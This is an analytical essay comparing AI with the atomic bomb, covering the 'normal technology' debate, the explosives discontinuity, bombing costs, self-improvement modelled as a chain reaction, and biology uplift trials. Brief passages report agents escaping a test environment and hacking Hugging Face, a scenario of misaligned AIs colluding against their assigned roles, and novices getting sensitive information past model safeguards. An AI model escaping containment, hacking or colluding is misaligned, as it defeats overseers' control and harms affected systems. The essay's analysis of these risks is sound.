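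The objection is much stronger as advice about policy than as reassurance about AI's dangers, because a technology with many uses can still be dangerous in one of them. Aircraft, for example, carried mail and passengers long before they were used to firebomb Tokyo. On policy, Klyman and Piliero want governments to limit what countries do with AI, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for naval encounters without giving up their ships. Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards bodies like those that regulate medicines and civil aviation. More recently, Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, blames nuclear analogies for steering AI policy off course.

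### Is "normal" the right word?

Much of the argument over *AI as Normal Technology* has been about how fast people adopt AI. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that such figures don't show what people use AI for. In a survey by the American Medical Association, only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Their original essay had made a similar point about the general public. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

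These numbers are too old to show how much people use AI now. They do show that one side is counting users while the other is counting hours and tasks.

The AI Futures Project also thinks the average user matters less than the boldest one. A careful hospital may take ten years to approve a new system, but an AI company can use its own latest model the next day. The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to bring about the largest changes. This is a good answer to evidence about hospitals, but it doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a better model still has to get past obstacles outside the laboratory before it changes much else.

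*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The bomb is a fair example, since the American stockpile also grew gradually and the result was still new. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if the theory allows for machines that replace people in much of their work within a few decades.

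Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, and wrote in their guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world and that they were not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Their central claim is that there are many steps between a more capable model and its effects on society, and that people can act at each one. They called this claim very weak, even "almost tautological". Someone could accept it and still expect AI to differ in kind from earlier technologies, because some of the steps could turn out to be short.

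They have since said more explicitly that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems, might prove them wrong. In 2025 they said that their approach would hold even if this happened, but they acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. In September he wrote that people could lose control of AI if the self-improvement loop became fully closed, and that such a loop is a better target for regulation than computing power. He still doubts that it would lead to superintelligence.

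### "AI is different" as an answer to everything

*But AI is Different*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes three exchanges and accuses people who fear AI of making arguments that no evidence could refute.

- Sceptics observe that people have controlled other people by force for thousands of years. The reply is that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any slave.
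- Sceptics observe that humans and chimpanzees do not pursue one goal at all costs. The reply is that a clever enough system would find ways to do so.
- Sceptics observe that AI progress depends on computer chips, which take time to make. The reply is that a slightly smarter system would find a way around the shortage.

In each case, one person offers a precedent and another imagines a future AI system powerful enough to make it irrelevant. Because nobody has built the system, the people who invoke it can give it whatever properties their argument requires. The post offers this as an explanation for why well-informed people who know the same facts put the risk of disaster anywhere from 1 to 50 percent.

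Such a premise keeps people from reaching agreement. Suppose one person thinks there is a 1 percent chance that AI is different in the relevant way and another thinks the chance is 50 percent. If every observation is equally likely whether or not AI is different, no observation should change either estimate. An observation ten times as likely if AI is different as if it is not would raise the estimates to about 9 and 91 percent. People who want to persuade others that AI is different therefore have to say what they expect to see that the others do not.

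The post also argues that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with the archives, so nobody should trust an armchair prediction about a machine that does not exist. In a comment below the post, an account that calls itself an autonomous AI agent replies that if the future is that hard to predict, nobody can be confident that AI will resemble earlier technologies either. It concludes that wide uncertainty about something so dangerous is a reason for caution. That seems fair, but how much caution is justified still depends on how likely the danger is.

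*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* takes up a similar dispute. It replies to Hanson, who estimates the danger from historical trends and complains that his critics call this arbitrary but offer no other basis. The post argues that developers have so far been lucky that no new ability could rapidly reinforce itself, and that there is no reason to be more than 90 percent sure of surviving the next steps. That figure is the kind of estimate *But AI is Different* objects to, because it isn't based on anything anyone has observed.

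People can have good reasons to abandon a precedent, however. The AI Futures Project recalls early March 2020, when some commentators thought a global pandemic unlikely because most outbreaks do not become one, while others, who turned out to be right, looked at how fast the new coronavirus was spreading in Wuhan. The AI Futures Project concedes that it might instead have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. But the example does show what a good reason looks like, because the people who worried about the virus had measured its growth and did not have to imagine a virus with unlimited powers.

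The best early writing about the bomb made claims that later events could prove wrong. Brodie had almost no experience of atomic war to draw on, but he named the rules of air defence that he expected to stop working, supported this with wartime figures and dated some of his forecasts. Anyone who claims that AI differs in kind could meet the same standard by naming an old rule, a measurement that would show it failing, and a date.

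Some people in the AI debate have made predictions of this kind, though few meet the whole standard.

| Prediction | Who made it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | A model that regularly beats such teams on the same questions |
| Automating every task in most office jobs will not cause a sudden change | Narayanan, 2026 | A jump in output as the last tasks pass to AI |
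| AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years | AI Futures Project, 2025 | No such loop by 2035 |

None of these would settle the whole dispute. A model could beat every human forecaster and still be a tool that people control. But a failed prediction would at least weaken its author's case, whereas "AI is different" on its own makes no prediction that could be checked.

### A weapon that acts by itself

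All seven ways a weapon can be new, from the damage it does to the kind of injury it causes, assume that a person decides when to use it. Many people who fear AI think this assumption makes the bomb a bad comparison. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists two features of AI that no bomb has: AI systems can already make decisions and act without a person intervening, and they can speed up their own development in a way no earlier technology could.

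The AI Futures Project thinks very capable AI would put everyone in the position of a spy agency. Ordinary computer security assumes that people know which of their tools they can trust. Spy agencies cannot assume this about their staff, so even with good passwords they have to worry that an employee secretly works for the enemy. If AI systems on both sides are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend, adding more AI to the defence would not help. In the worst ending of the group's scenario, the American and Chinese systems ignore their assigned roles and strike a deal with each other.

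Brodie's remedy, the threat of retaliation, may fail here too, because it is not clear what an AI system would have to lose.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents do things that nobody authorised. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that worked together to break out of a test environment and hack Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. This shows that AI systems can literally "act by themselves", but not that they can escape human control permanently.

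*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that it is hard to defend the claim that AI is unlike every earlier technology, because automatic planning, learning from feedback and self-copying software all have long histories. It also distinguishes a model, which only produces outputs, from an agent, which can carry out actions, and from the service around them, which has permissions and people responsible for it. How much an AI system can do by itself depends on all three, so people can limit it by changing them, though such limits can fail, as they did in the Hugging Face case.

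In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) denies that the leading companies can build superintelligence. He thinks many technical breakthroughs are missing and that larger language models will not supply them. He calls the idea that AI will find the breakthroughs itself a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. The idea's age is weak evidence against it, since Szilard's idea of a chain reaction was twelve years old when Hiroshima was bombed. Newport's claim about missing breakthroughs matters more, but it would be much less reassuring if AI were already doing a good part of the research.

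In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates the argument into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim involves the direction, speed and scale of change, so someone can accept that AI will do more and more AI research and still doubt that the world will change within a few years.

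### Whether the limits outside the laboratory hold

Some critics compare AI to electricity because it can be useful in every industry, and they think the comparison with the bomb makes it look too dangerous. Others stress that AI can make decisions, and they think the comparison makes it look too safe. A technology can have both features, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* lists both. The two groups disagree about how far people would remain in charge of such a technology.

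Both now consider recursive self-improvement a serious possibility, and neither expects it to happen all at once. The AI Futures Project says its forecasts contain very steep curves but no discontinuities. They disagree about whether AI systems that improve themselves could overcome external limits, such as the supply of chips, the time experiments take and the rules of institutions.

Narayanan expects people to keep the parts of a job that are hard to specify, and those parts to limit how fast the whole job gets done. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of a project instantly, people take as long as ever over the remaining tenth, and each step has to wait for the one before. The project then goes only ten times faster, however good the AI becomes. If people do a hundredth of the work, the limit rises to a hundred times, and if they do none of it, only the outside limits remain. So he wants to keep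 people in the process and worries about a loop that removes them.

The AI Futures Project thinks AI would overcome many of these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor had given the example of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how fast their makers could test them on real roads. The AI Futures Project replied that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so a better learner would need far less practice. It added that superintelligence could influence officials to cut red tape.

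The example of the teenager is a good answer to the claim that learning has to be slow, but it does not apply to every limit. A better learner might need fewer patients in a drug trial, but it would still have to wait five years to observe a side effect that takes five years to appear.

The answer should appear first in AI research, because it has few regulators and no patients. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. None of the work had yet reached the highest level of automation on the company's scale. Narayanan replied that delegating tasks is not the same as making faster progress. He cited software companies that still need engineers and release new products only moderately faster, even though AI now writes nearly all their code.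 OpenAI wrote that month that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, reads the trend very differently. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause. If Narayanan is right, AI could come to lead nearly all research without new methods arriving much faster than before, but if Christiano is right, new methods should start to arrive much faster well before that point.

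## Was the bomb a sudden and cheap advance, and is AI?

Narayanan defends his view of AI as a normal technology only as long as there is no discontinuity, meaning a jump in a measure of technical progress far above its past trend. The atomic bomb is the usual example of such a jump. People in the 1940s also thought it had made destruction cheap. There is very good evidence that the bomb was a sudden advance, but whether the first bombs were cheap depends on which costs are counted.

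### Seven thousand years of progress

*Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* is one of a series of case studies of possible discontinuities from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. It scores each explosive by the number of kilograms of TNT that would release as much energy as one kilogram of that explosive, so TNT scores 1.

They assumed that explosives had improved exponentially, by the same percentage each year, and calculated that the old trend would have taken about 7,000 years to reach the Nagasaki bomb. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as good as TNT, and that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as good. That is about eleven doublings, so the 7,000-year estimate implies that explosives had been doubling in power about once every 630 years.

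The exact figure means little, because the trend runs from medieval gunpowder to the 1940s with few data points in between. When AI Impacts left out gunpowder, or assumed that explosives had improved by a fixed amount each year, it still found that the bomb was more than 3,000 years ahead of the trend. Even if explosives had been improving ten times as fast as AI Impacts estimated, the bomb would have been about 700 years ahead.

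Energy per kilogram exaggerates what the bomb could do to a city. The Nagasaki bomb weighed a little under five tons and yielded 21 kilotons. By the two-thirds rule, it did as much blast damage as about 760 well-spread one-ton bombs, or roughly 160 times its own weight in ordinary bombs. That is far less than the factor of 4,500 for energy per kilogram, but still an enormous gain for an air force that can carry only a limited weight.

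Someone looking only at the record of explosives would not have expected the jump, but it did not surprise the people who understood its cause. Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that after news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each saw that a chain reaction might be possible, within about a week of one another. That April the *New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of large fission explosions.

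### Was it cheaper than TNT?

AI Impacts also looked at cost and found no clear advance. It gives all prices in 2014 dollars per ton of TNT equivalent.

| Explosive | Price per ton |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, a common ingredient of wartime bombs | $5,600 |
| TNT | about $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, at the margin | about $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, on average | about $111,000 |

The marginal price is the cost of making one more bomb once the factories exist. The average price is the cost of the whole project divided by the nine bombs the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests.

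AI Impacts rightly calls this evidence weak. The marginal price comes from one story about the Nagasaki mission. Just before take-off, an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what the bomb cost, and Sweeney said about $25 million. The average price assumes that the project cost $20 billion in 2014 dollars, but AI Impacts also quotes an estimate of $26 billion, which would raise the average price to about $144,000.

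The price of TNT is uncertain too. AI Impacts dates it to 1920, but its footnote cites hearings on a 1918 spending bill. American prices rose by about a third between those years, so a 1918 price would be nearer $14,000 in 2014 dollars, not far below the marginal price of the atomic bomb. AI Impacts also compares the price of a complete atomic bomb with that of loose explosive, without a casing or fuse.

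A different source for the marginal price reverses the result. Brodie and colleagues reported Oppenheimer's estimate that the existing factories could bring the cost of a bomb down to about $1 million. That comes to about $670 per ton in 2014 dollars, a sixteenth of the price of TNT. Oppenheimer's figure was a forecast, while Sweeney was talking about a bomb that existed, but Oppenheimer seems to have been right that the cost would fall. A 2013 American plan for 3,000 weapons came to about $400 per ton, although some of these may have been rebuilt old weapons.

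Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests why a weapon thousands of times as powerful started out at roughly the same price. She guesses that the government could have made the bomb much more cheaply but paid to have it sooner, because in a war speed was worth paying for until the bomb was only about as good value as older weapons. She calls this speculative, but Ord's history supports the idea that haste added to the cost. The Americans tried every promising way of separating uranium at once, and the uranium bomb ended up costing about three times as much to develop as the plutonium bomb. They also gave up on centrifuges, which small teams got working after the war and which proved about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

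### The cost of destroying a square mile

Military planners cared more about the cost of destroying a city than about the price of TNT. In December 1945 Senator Thomas Hart asked Oppenheimer to explain a remark that atomic weapons could be cheap. Oppenheimer replied that he had seen a figure of $10 for each pound of explosive delivered to the enemy. He did not know whether the figure was reliable, but thought it was "surely not a crazy one". Ptak (2019), a bookseller who collects documents of the period, reprints his answer.

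At that price, delivering 10,000 tons would cost $200 million, and Oppenheimer said an atomic bomb and the means of delivering it would cost far less. Hart objected that ordinary bombs spread their damage over a wider area. Oppenheimer replied that he had already allowed for this by using 10,000 tons, which was less than the bomb's real energy. He estimated that the atomic bomb was more than 100 times cheaper for the same tonnage and 10 to 100 times cheaper for the same area.

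The physicist William Shockley, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, did a similar calculation in late 1945 for a group advising on the control of atomic weapons. *William Shockley on the Economics of the "Atomic Bomb Art"* (Ptak, 2008) reports his estimate that destroying a square mile cost $6.5 million with ordinary bombs and about $600,000 with atomic ones. He expected the cost of atomic bombing to fall to a tenth of that, and thought the low cost would let small nations do great damage.

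General Arnold argued publicly in 1946 that destruction from the air had become "too cheap and easy". In a chapter described in Time's *World War III Preview*, he wrote that with $200 million worth of atomic bombs, the B-29s could have done in one day everything they did to Japan. The 93 city raids in the Strategic Bombing Survey's comparison destroyed an average of 1.8 square miles each, or about 167 square miles in all, so Arnold's figure implies about $1.2 million per square mile.

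Brodie, who had argued with Arnold about defence, agreed with him that the bomb made destroying cities "an immeasurably cheaper process", because the attacker needed fewer aircraft as well as fewer bombs. If there were 20 bombs in August 1945, each had cost $100 million, as much as a battleship. But a bomb that cost $1 million would be cheaper than two B-17 bombers, and he thought it could do a billion dollars' worth of damage.

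Brodie's point about aircraft explains most of the disagreement with AI Impacts. The Survey estimated that matching the damage at Hiroshima with ordinary bombs would take 220 B-29s and about 2,100 tons of bombs. At the price of TNT, the bombs would cost about $1.6 million in 1945 dollars, though many would be incendiaries. If the force lost aircraft at the same rate as the March raid on Tokyo, it would lose about nine, with roughly 100 crew. Replacing the aircraft, at about $600,000 each, would cost another $5.4 million.

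The force would also need fuel, airfields, mechanics, trained crews and ships to supply them. Oppenheimer's $10 per pound presumably covers most of this, and brings the total to $42 million, or about $190,000 per bomber. The explosive would be only about 4 percent of that. Delivering an atomic bomb costs money too. Three B-29s flew to Hiroshima, one with the bomb and two to take measurements and photographs, and at $190,000 each they add about $600,000 to the bomb's price.

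| What the price includes | 220 ordinary bombers | One atomic bomb | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs only, with Sweeney's $25 million for the atomic bomb | $1.6 million | $25 million | Ordinary, by about 15 times |
| Bombs and lost aircraft | $7 million | $25 million | Ordinary, by about 4 times |
| Everything needed to deliver them | $42 million | $26 million | Atomic, by about 1.6 times |
| The same, with the whole project spread over nine bombs | $42 million | $223 million | Ordinary, by about 5 times |
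| The same, with Oppenheimer's forecast of $1 million per bomb | $42 million | $1.6 million | Atomic, by about 27 times |

Which row to use depends on the decision being made. A government deciding in 1942 whether to start the project should have looked at the whole cost, while a government that already had the factories should have looked at the price of the next bomb. Arnold, Shockley and Brodie were thinking about the next war, so it made sense for them to use the lower prices. But the bombs of 1945 were not yet a bargain by this measure.

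The comparison also depends on which conventional raid is chosen. At $10 per pound, the average raid in the Survey's table cost about $12.5 million per square mile, ten times Arnold's implied price. The March raid on Tokyo cost only about $2.1 million per square mile, less than twice his price. Fire was a very cheap weapon against a crowded wooden city in dry, windy weather, but an attacker could not count on those conditions.

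Losses were also much heavier against a country with strong defences. The Survey's summary report on Europe, reprinted in Air University's *Strategic Bombing Surveys*, lists almost 2.7 million tons of bombs dropped, more than 40,000 aircraft lost or damaged beyond repair, and about 158,500 men lost. At that rate, delivering 2,100 tons would have meant losing about 31 aircraft and 123 men. These totals include fighters and other air operations, so they overstate the losses on bombing raids alone, but bombers over Germany needed fighters.

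American nuclear forces stayed expensive even as bombs became cheaper, because the government bought thousands more. *Atomic Audit*, a study edited by Stephen Schwartz and quoted by AI Impacts, put total American nuclear spending at more than $5 trillion and objected that nobody had ever checked whether the weapons were good value.

### Two kinds of suddenness

AI Impacts studied explosives because people use the bomb as an example when they argue about how suddenly AI might advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI might destroy humanity, compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction. Grace thinks people easily confuse his comparison with the jump in explosive power, which has a different cause.

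Splitting nuclei releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. Grace puts the energy in a kilogram of TNT at 4.6 megajoules and in a kilogram of uranium at about 80 million. Her table has nothing between the best chemical fuel and the weakest nuclear source, which holds more than a thousand times as much energy. Even a badly designed nuclear bomb would therefore beat TNT by a wide margin.

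A reader of Grace's post objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, and gave the example of the Davy Crockett, an American warhead with a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. But the warhead weighed about 50 pounds, so it released about 400 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. The example shows that a nuclear explosion can be small, but not that there is a gradual path from chemical to nuclear energy.

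Yudkowsky's comparison is about the chain reaction in a single pile of uranium. Some of the neutrons from each fission escape without splitting another nucleus. If each fission causes an average of *k* further fissions, then after *n* rounds the number of fissions has changed by a factor of *k* to the power *n*.

After 1,000 rounds, 1,000 fissions grow to about 21 million if *k* is 1.01, but die out if *k* is 0.99. Adding uranium to the pile raises *k*, because each neutron is then less likely to escape. So a small addition can turn a reaction that would die out into one with runaway growth. In a bomb *k* is much higher. Ord says a useful explosion needs growth of more than 20 powers of ten, and at *k* = 2 the first 20 take only about 67 rounds.

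In the comparison, intelligence takes the place of uranium. AI that is slightly too weak to improve itself much would depend on people for nearly all its progress. Above some threshold, each improvement would enable more than one further improvement of the same size, and progress would soon be too fast for people to follow.

Grace accepts that this might be a useful analogy, but she denies that the bomb's 7,000-year jump is evidence for it. Ordinary explosives also work by chain reactions, yet they improved very slowly. Nuclear weapons were so much more powerful because of the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and she sees nothing like that gap in AI. She seems right. Even if every number in the AI Impacts study is correct, the numbers don't show whether AI will cross a threshold of its own.

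### Has AI jumped?

So far, the measured progress of AI looks fast but gradual rather than sudden. The AI Security Institute estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, but each model followed weaker ones that could do shorter tasks. There were no such intermediate stages between TNT and fission bombs.

However, a discontinuity is a departure from a trend, and the AI trend is already very fast. A model eight times as good as the trend predicted would be three doublings ahead, or about 14 months early, while the same improvement in explosives would have been about 1,900 years early. AI could match the bomb's jump of eleven doublings in about four years and four months without departing from its trend.

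This makes the absence of a discontinuity less reassuring than it sounds. Laws, companies and armies need time to adapt, even when a change is predicted. Task length, like energy per kilogram, also doesn't measure harm, so a model that can work on a task for twice as long won't necessarily do twice as much damage.

### Is AI research feeding on itself?

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. This share is relevant to the comparison with a chain reaction, but it is not *k*, because it does not show whether each improvement leads to a larger or a smaller one.

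The effect on speed is also probably smaller than the share suggests. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly but people took as long as before to do the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. It could go faster if Claude also ran experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for, and slower if people spent long hours checking its work.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project published in November 2026, relies on a more useful kind of evidence, an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Its forecasters now all think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually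 every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

We would expect a speed-up as AI approached a threshold, but one could also appear if AI never reached it. The same is true of a pile of uranium when *k* is below 1 and neutrons arrive from outside. Each fission they start leads to 1/(1 − *k*) fissions in all, which is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Physicists can measure this multiplication as they add uranium, and so predict when the pile will become critical. If human researchers are like the neutrons from outside, AI would multiply their work more and more before it could keep going without them. But nobody knows how much a better model adds to *k*, or how quickly new improvements get harder to find, which would reduce *k*.

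The time between equal improvements would be better evidence. If AI makes research twice as fast and the speed then stays at that level, each doubling in ability takes half as long as it used to, but the intervals do not keep shrinking. In a runaway loop, each doubling would take less time than the one before. If one doubling took eight months, the next took 4.7, and each later one was shorter in the same proportion, the whole series would fit into about 19 months, however many doublings there were.

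The AI Security Institute has estimated the doubling time at eight months and at 4.7 months, but these estimates do not show that self-improvement is happening. They describe a trend over many models, not the lengths of two successive doublings, and more money or computing power could also have made the trend steeper. Several doublings in a row, each clearly shorter than the last even though spending had not sped up, would be much harder to explain without self-improvement.

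Such a loop would eventually reach a limit, perhaps the supply of chips, as a nuclear chain reaction does. The explosion blows the uranium apart, *k* falls below 1 and the reaction stops. At Hiroshima this happened after less than 1 kilogram of the bomb's 64 kilograms of uranium had split.

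## Do AI systems let people do what they could not do before?

To find out whether AI models help people do harm, researchers measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Fast progress in AI does not show that models help anyone do harm. Most of the evidence is about biology, where people fear that models could help someone make dangerous viruses. Computing has produced clearer examples of AI doing something that nobody had done before.

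### What a search engine already offers

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, gave the best-known version of the "nothing new" objection in March 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that a language model doesn't help anyone who already has a search engine and a library build a biological or chemical weapon. He added that having instructions is very different from having a weapon. As an example, he said he could write out precisely how to build a rocket engine, but even 50 experienced engineers would blow up a dozen engines before one worked.

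He also said that no country had ever used biological weapons, because governments could not protect their own people from them. This is wrong, since Japan attacked Chinese cities with plague during the Second World War.

LeCun's point about instructions makes his argument stronger than de Seversky's, because it concerns what holds attackers back. If an attacker needs information, materials, practical skill and a willingness to kill, and only information is easy to get, then even a much better source of information changes very little. The history of the bomb offers some support for this. Anyone could read the Smyth Report in 1945, but seven years later only one other country had tested an atomic bomb, because the factories were hard to build.

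*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the objection into a method. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. The method is for assessing the marginal risk of open models, which anyone can download and run. Marginal risk is the harm these models add beyond what people could already do by other means. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps.

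1. Say exactly what the threat is.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Work out how good the existing defences are.
4. Give evidence of how much risk the models add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how much risk open models added for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that earlier studies had often disagreed because each covered only some of the steps in assessing that risk.

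This method does not automatically favour the "nothing new" objection. An analyst who applied it to the atomic bomb in August 1945 and stopped at the fourth step might have concluded that the bomb added little to the fire raids. But at the fifth step, the analyst would have had to address Brodie's point that a defence good enough against ordinary bombers would fail against atomic ones.

The answer also depends on what the analyst compares a model with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial comparing how much the company's new model and Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. Anthropic instead measures its models against the tools available in 2023, when AI was much weaker.

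Reflection's comparison makes sense for a company deciding whether to release one model, because people would still have Kimi K3 if the company withheld its own. But the comparison can hide a large cumulative change. If each of ten successive models adds 20 percent to what an attacker can do, every release looks fairly harmless, yet after the tenth, attackers are about six times as capable as they were before the first.

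### The studies of 2024

The first studies mostly supported LeCun. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two of them. OpenAI tested 100 people, half biologists with doctorates and half students, on questions about making biological threats. Those with GPT-4 and the internet did slightly better than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. The research institute RAND had teams plan an imaginary attack with or without a model, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

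In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) ask whether, despite the RAND result, the same teams could later have settled on a deadlier weapon or found another way to use the models. They also warn against inferring future risks only from past experience, which they call the Lucretius problem.

Neither study is much of a guide to current models, because the leading models of late 2026 are far better at biology than GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. LeCun was probably right about the models he was discussing, at least for people who could already use a library well.

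### Novices in the laboratory

Two larger trials took place in 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners in a laboratory, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested them at a computer. Anthropic ran the three smaller trials of 2026 in the table below.

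| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, summer 2025 | 153 novices | Internet only | 5.2 percent completed the main tasks with AI, 6.6 percent without |
| Computer tasks, 2025 | 57 novices | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Written plans, April 2026 | 28 biologists with doctorates | Internet only, or an older model | 4.3 critical errors on average with the newer model, 6.6 with the older one |
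| Crop disease exercise, June 2026 | 6 biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI expert | Specialists and generalists, all with AI | Two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team |
| The same exercise, September 2026 | 5 biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI expert | Specialists and generalists, all with AI | Specialists marginally ahead |

In the laboratory trial, 77 people could use AI models and the internet, while 76 could use only the internet. They worked for eight weeks without a teacher, using a harmless virus, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had some of their safeguards turned off. One of the organisers explained why they ran the trial in an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on questions about problems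 in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether such a model would help a beginner do laboratory work.

AI apparently helped only a little in the trial. Four people with AI and five without it completed the three main tasks. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

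Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is more informative than the estimate itself, because it suggests that the models of mid-2025 probably did not triple novices' chances of success in the laboratory, though they may have helped.

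Some of the details favour LeCun. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the group with AI lost confidence in it over the weeks. But that group got further than the other at 21 of the 22 steps the organisers tracked, so it might have pulled ahead with more time.

The five people who succeeded without AI are some evidence against LeCun's second point. They had almost no laboratory experience and no teacher, yet they did work that he expected to be very hard. Making a weapon would be much harder, because the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the work and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. But the result suggests that the risk without AI may be larger than people assume, which is easy to overlook in a study that measures only marginal risk.

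### Novices at the computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. Their participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest, and were about four times as accurate with AI as without it (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

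Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models. 89.6 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study counts directly against LeCun's claim about search engines, because the comparison group could use one.

Chan and colleagues conclude that AI mainly helps with digital tasks, and that physical work and practical skill remain substantial barriers. Both trials are consistent with this, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from people's limited practical skill and how much from bad advice.

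*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines whether participants failed one task in the laboratory trial because they didn't know what to do or because they couldn't carry it out. Researchers at RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio reread the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had chosen the right ones, but only 12 finished the task. This made it look as if most had understood what to do but failed at the lab work.

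The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate among people with a workable plan was 41 percent, not 21 percent. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and done equally well, about 25 would have finished, roughly twice as many as did. This estimate is optimistic because the people who got the plan right may also have been better in the laboratory.

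Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes made by the models in the trial. The trial's null result therefore partly reflects the faults of older models, and a trial with newer ones might well find more uplift. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, go further, arguing that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, which makes inexperience a weak safeguard. They rely largely on the roughly 60 years of experience that they and their co-authors have in total, so a repeat of the trial would be better evidence.

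### People who already know some biology

A null result for novices is also weak evidence about experts. Someone who doesn't know the subject may not recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. An expert can do both, but needs less help to begin with. Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain mostly speed and breadth, and states to gain relatively less because they already have so much capability. Yet a small improvement could matter more for a state with laboratories and trained staff than a large improvement would for a novice.

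GPT-4 may have helped biologists more than students in OpenAI's 2024 study. The biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

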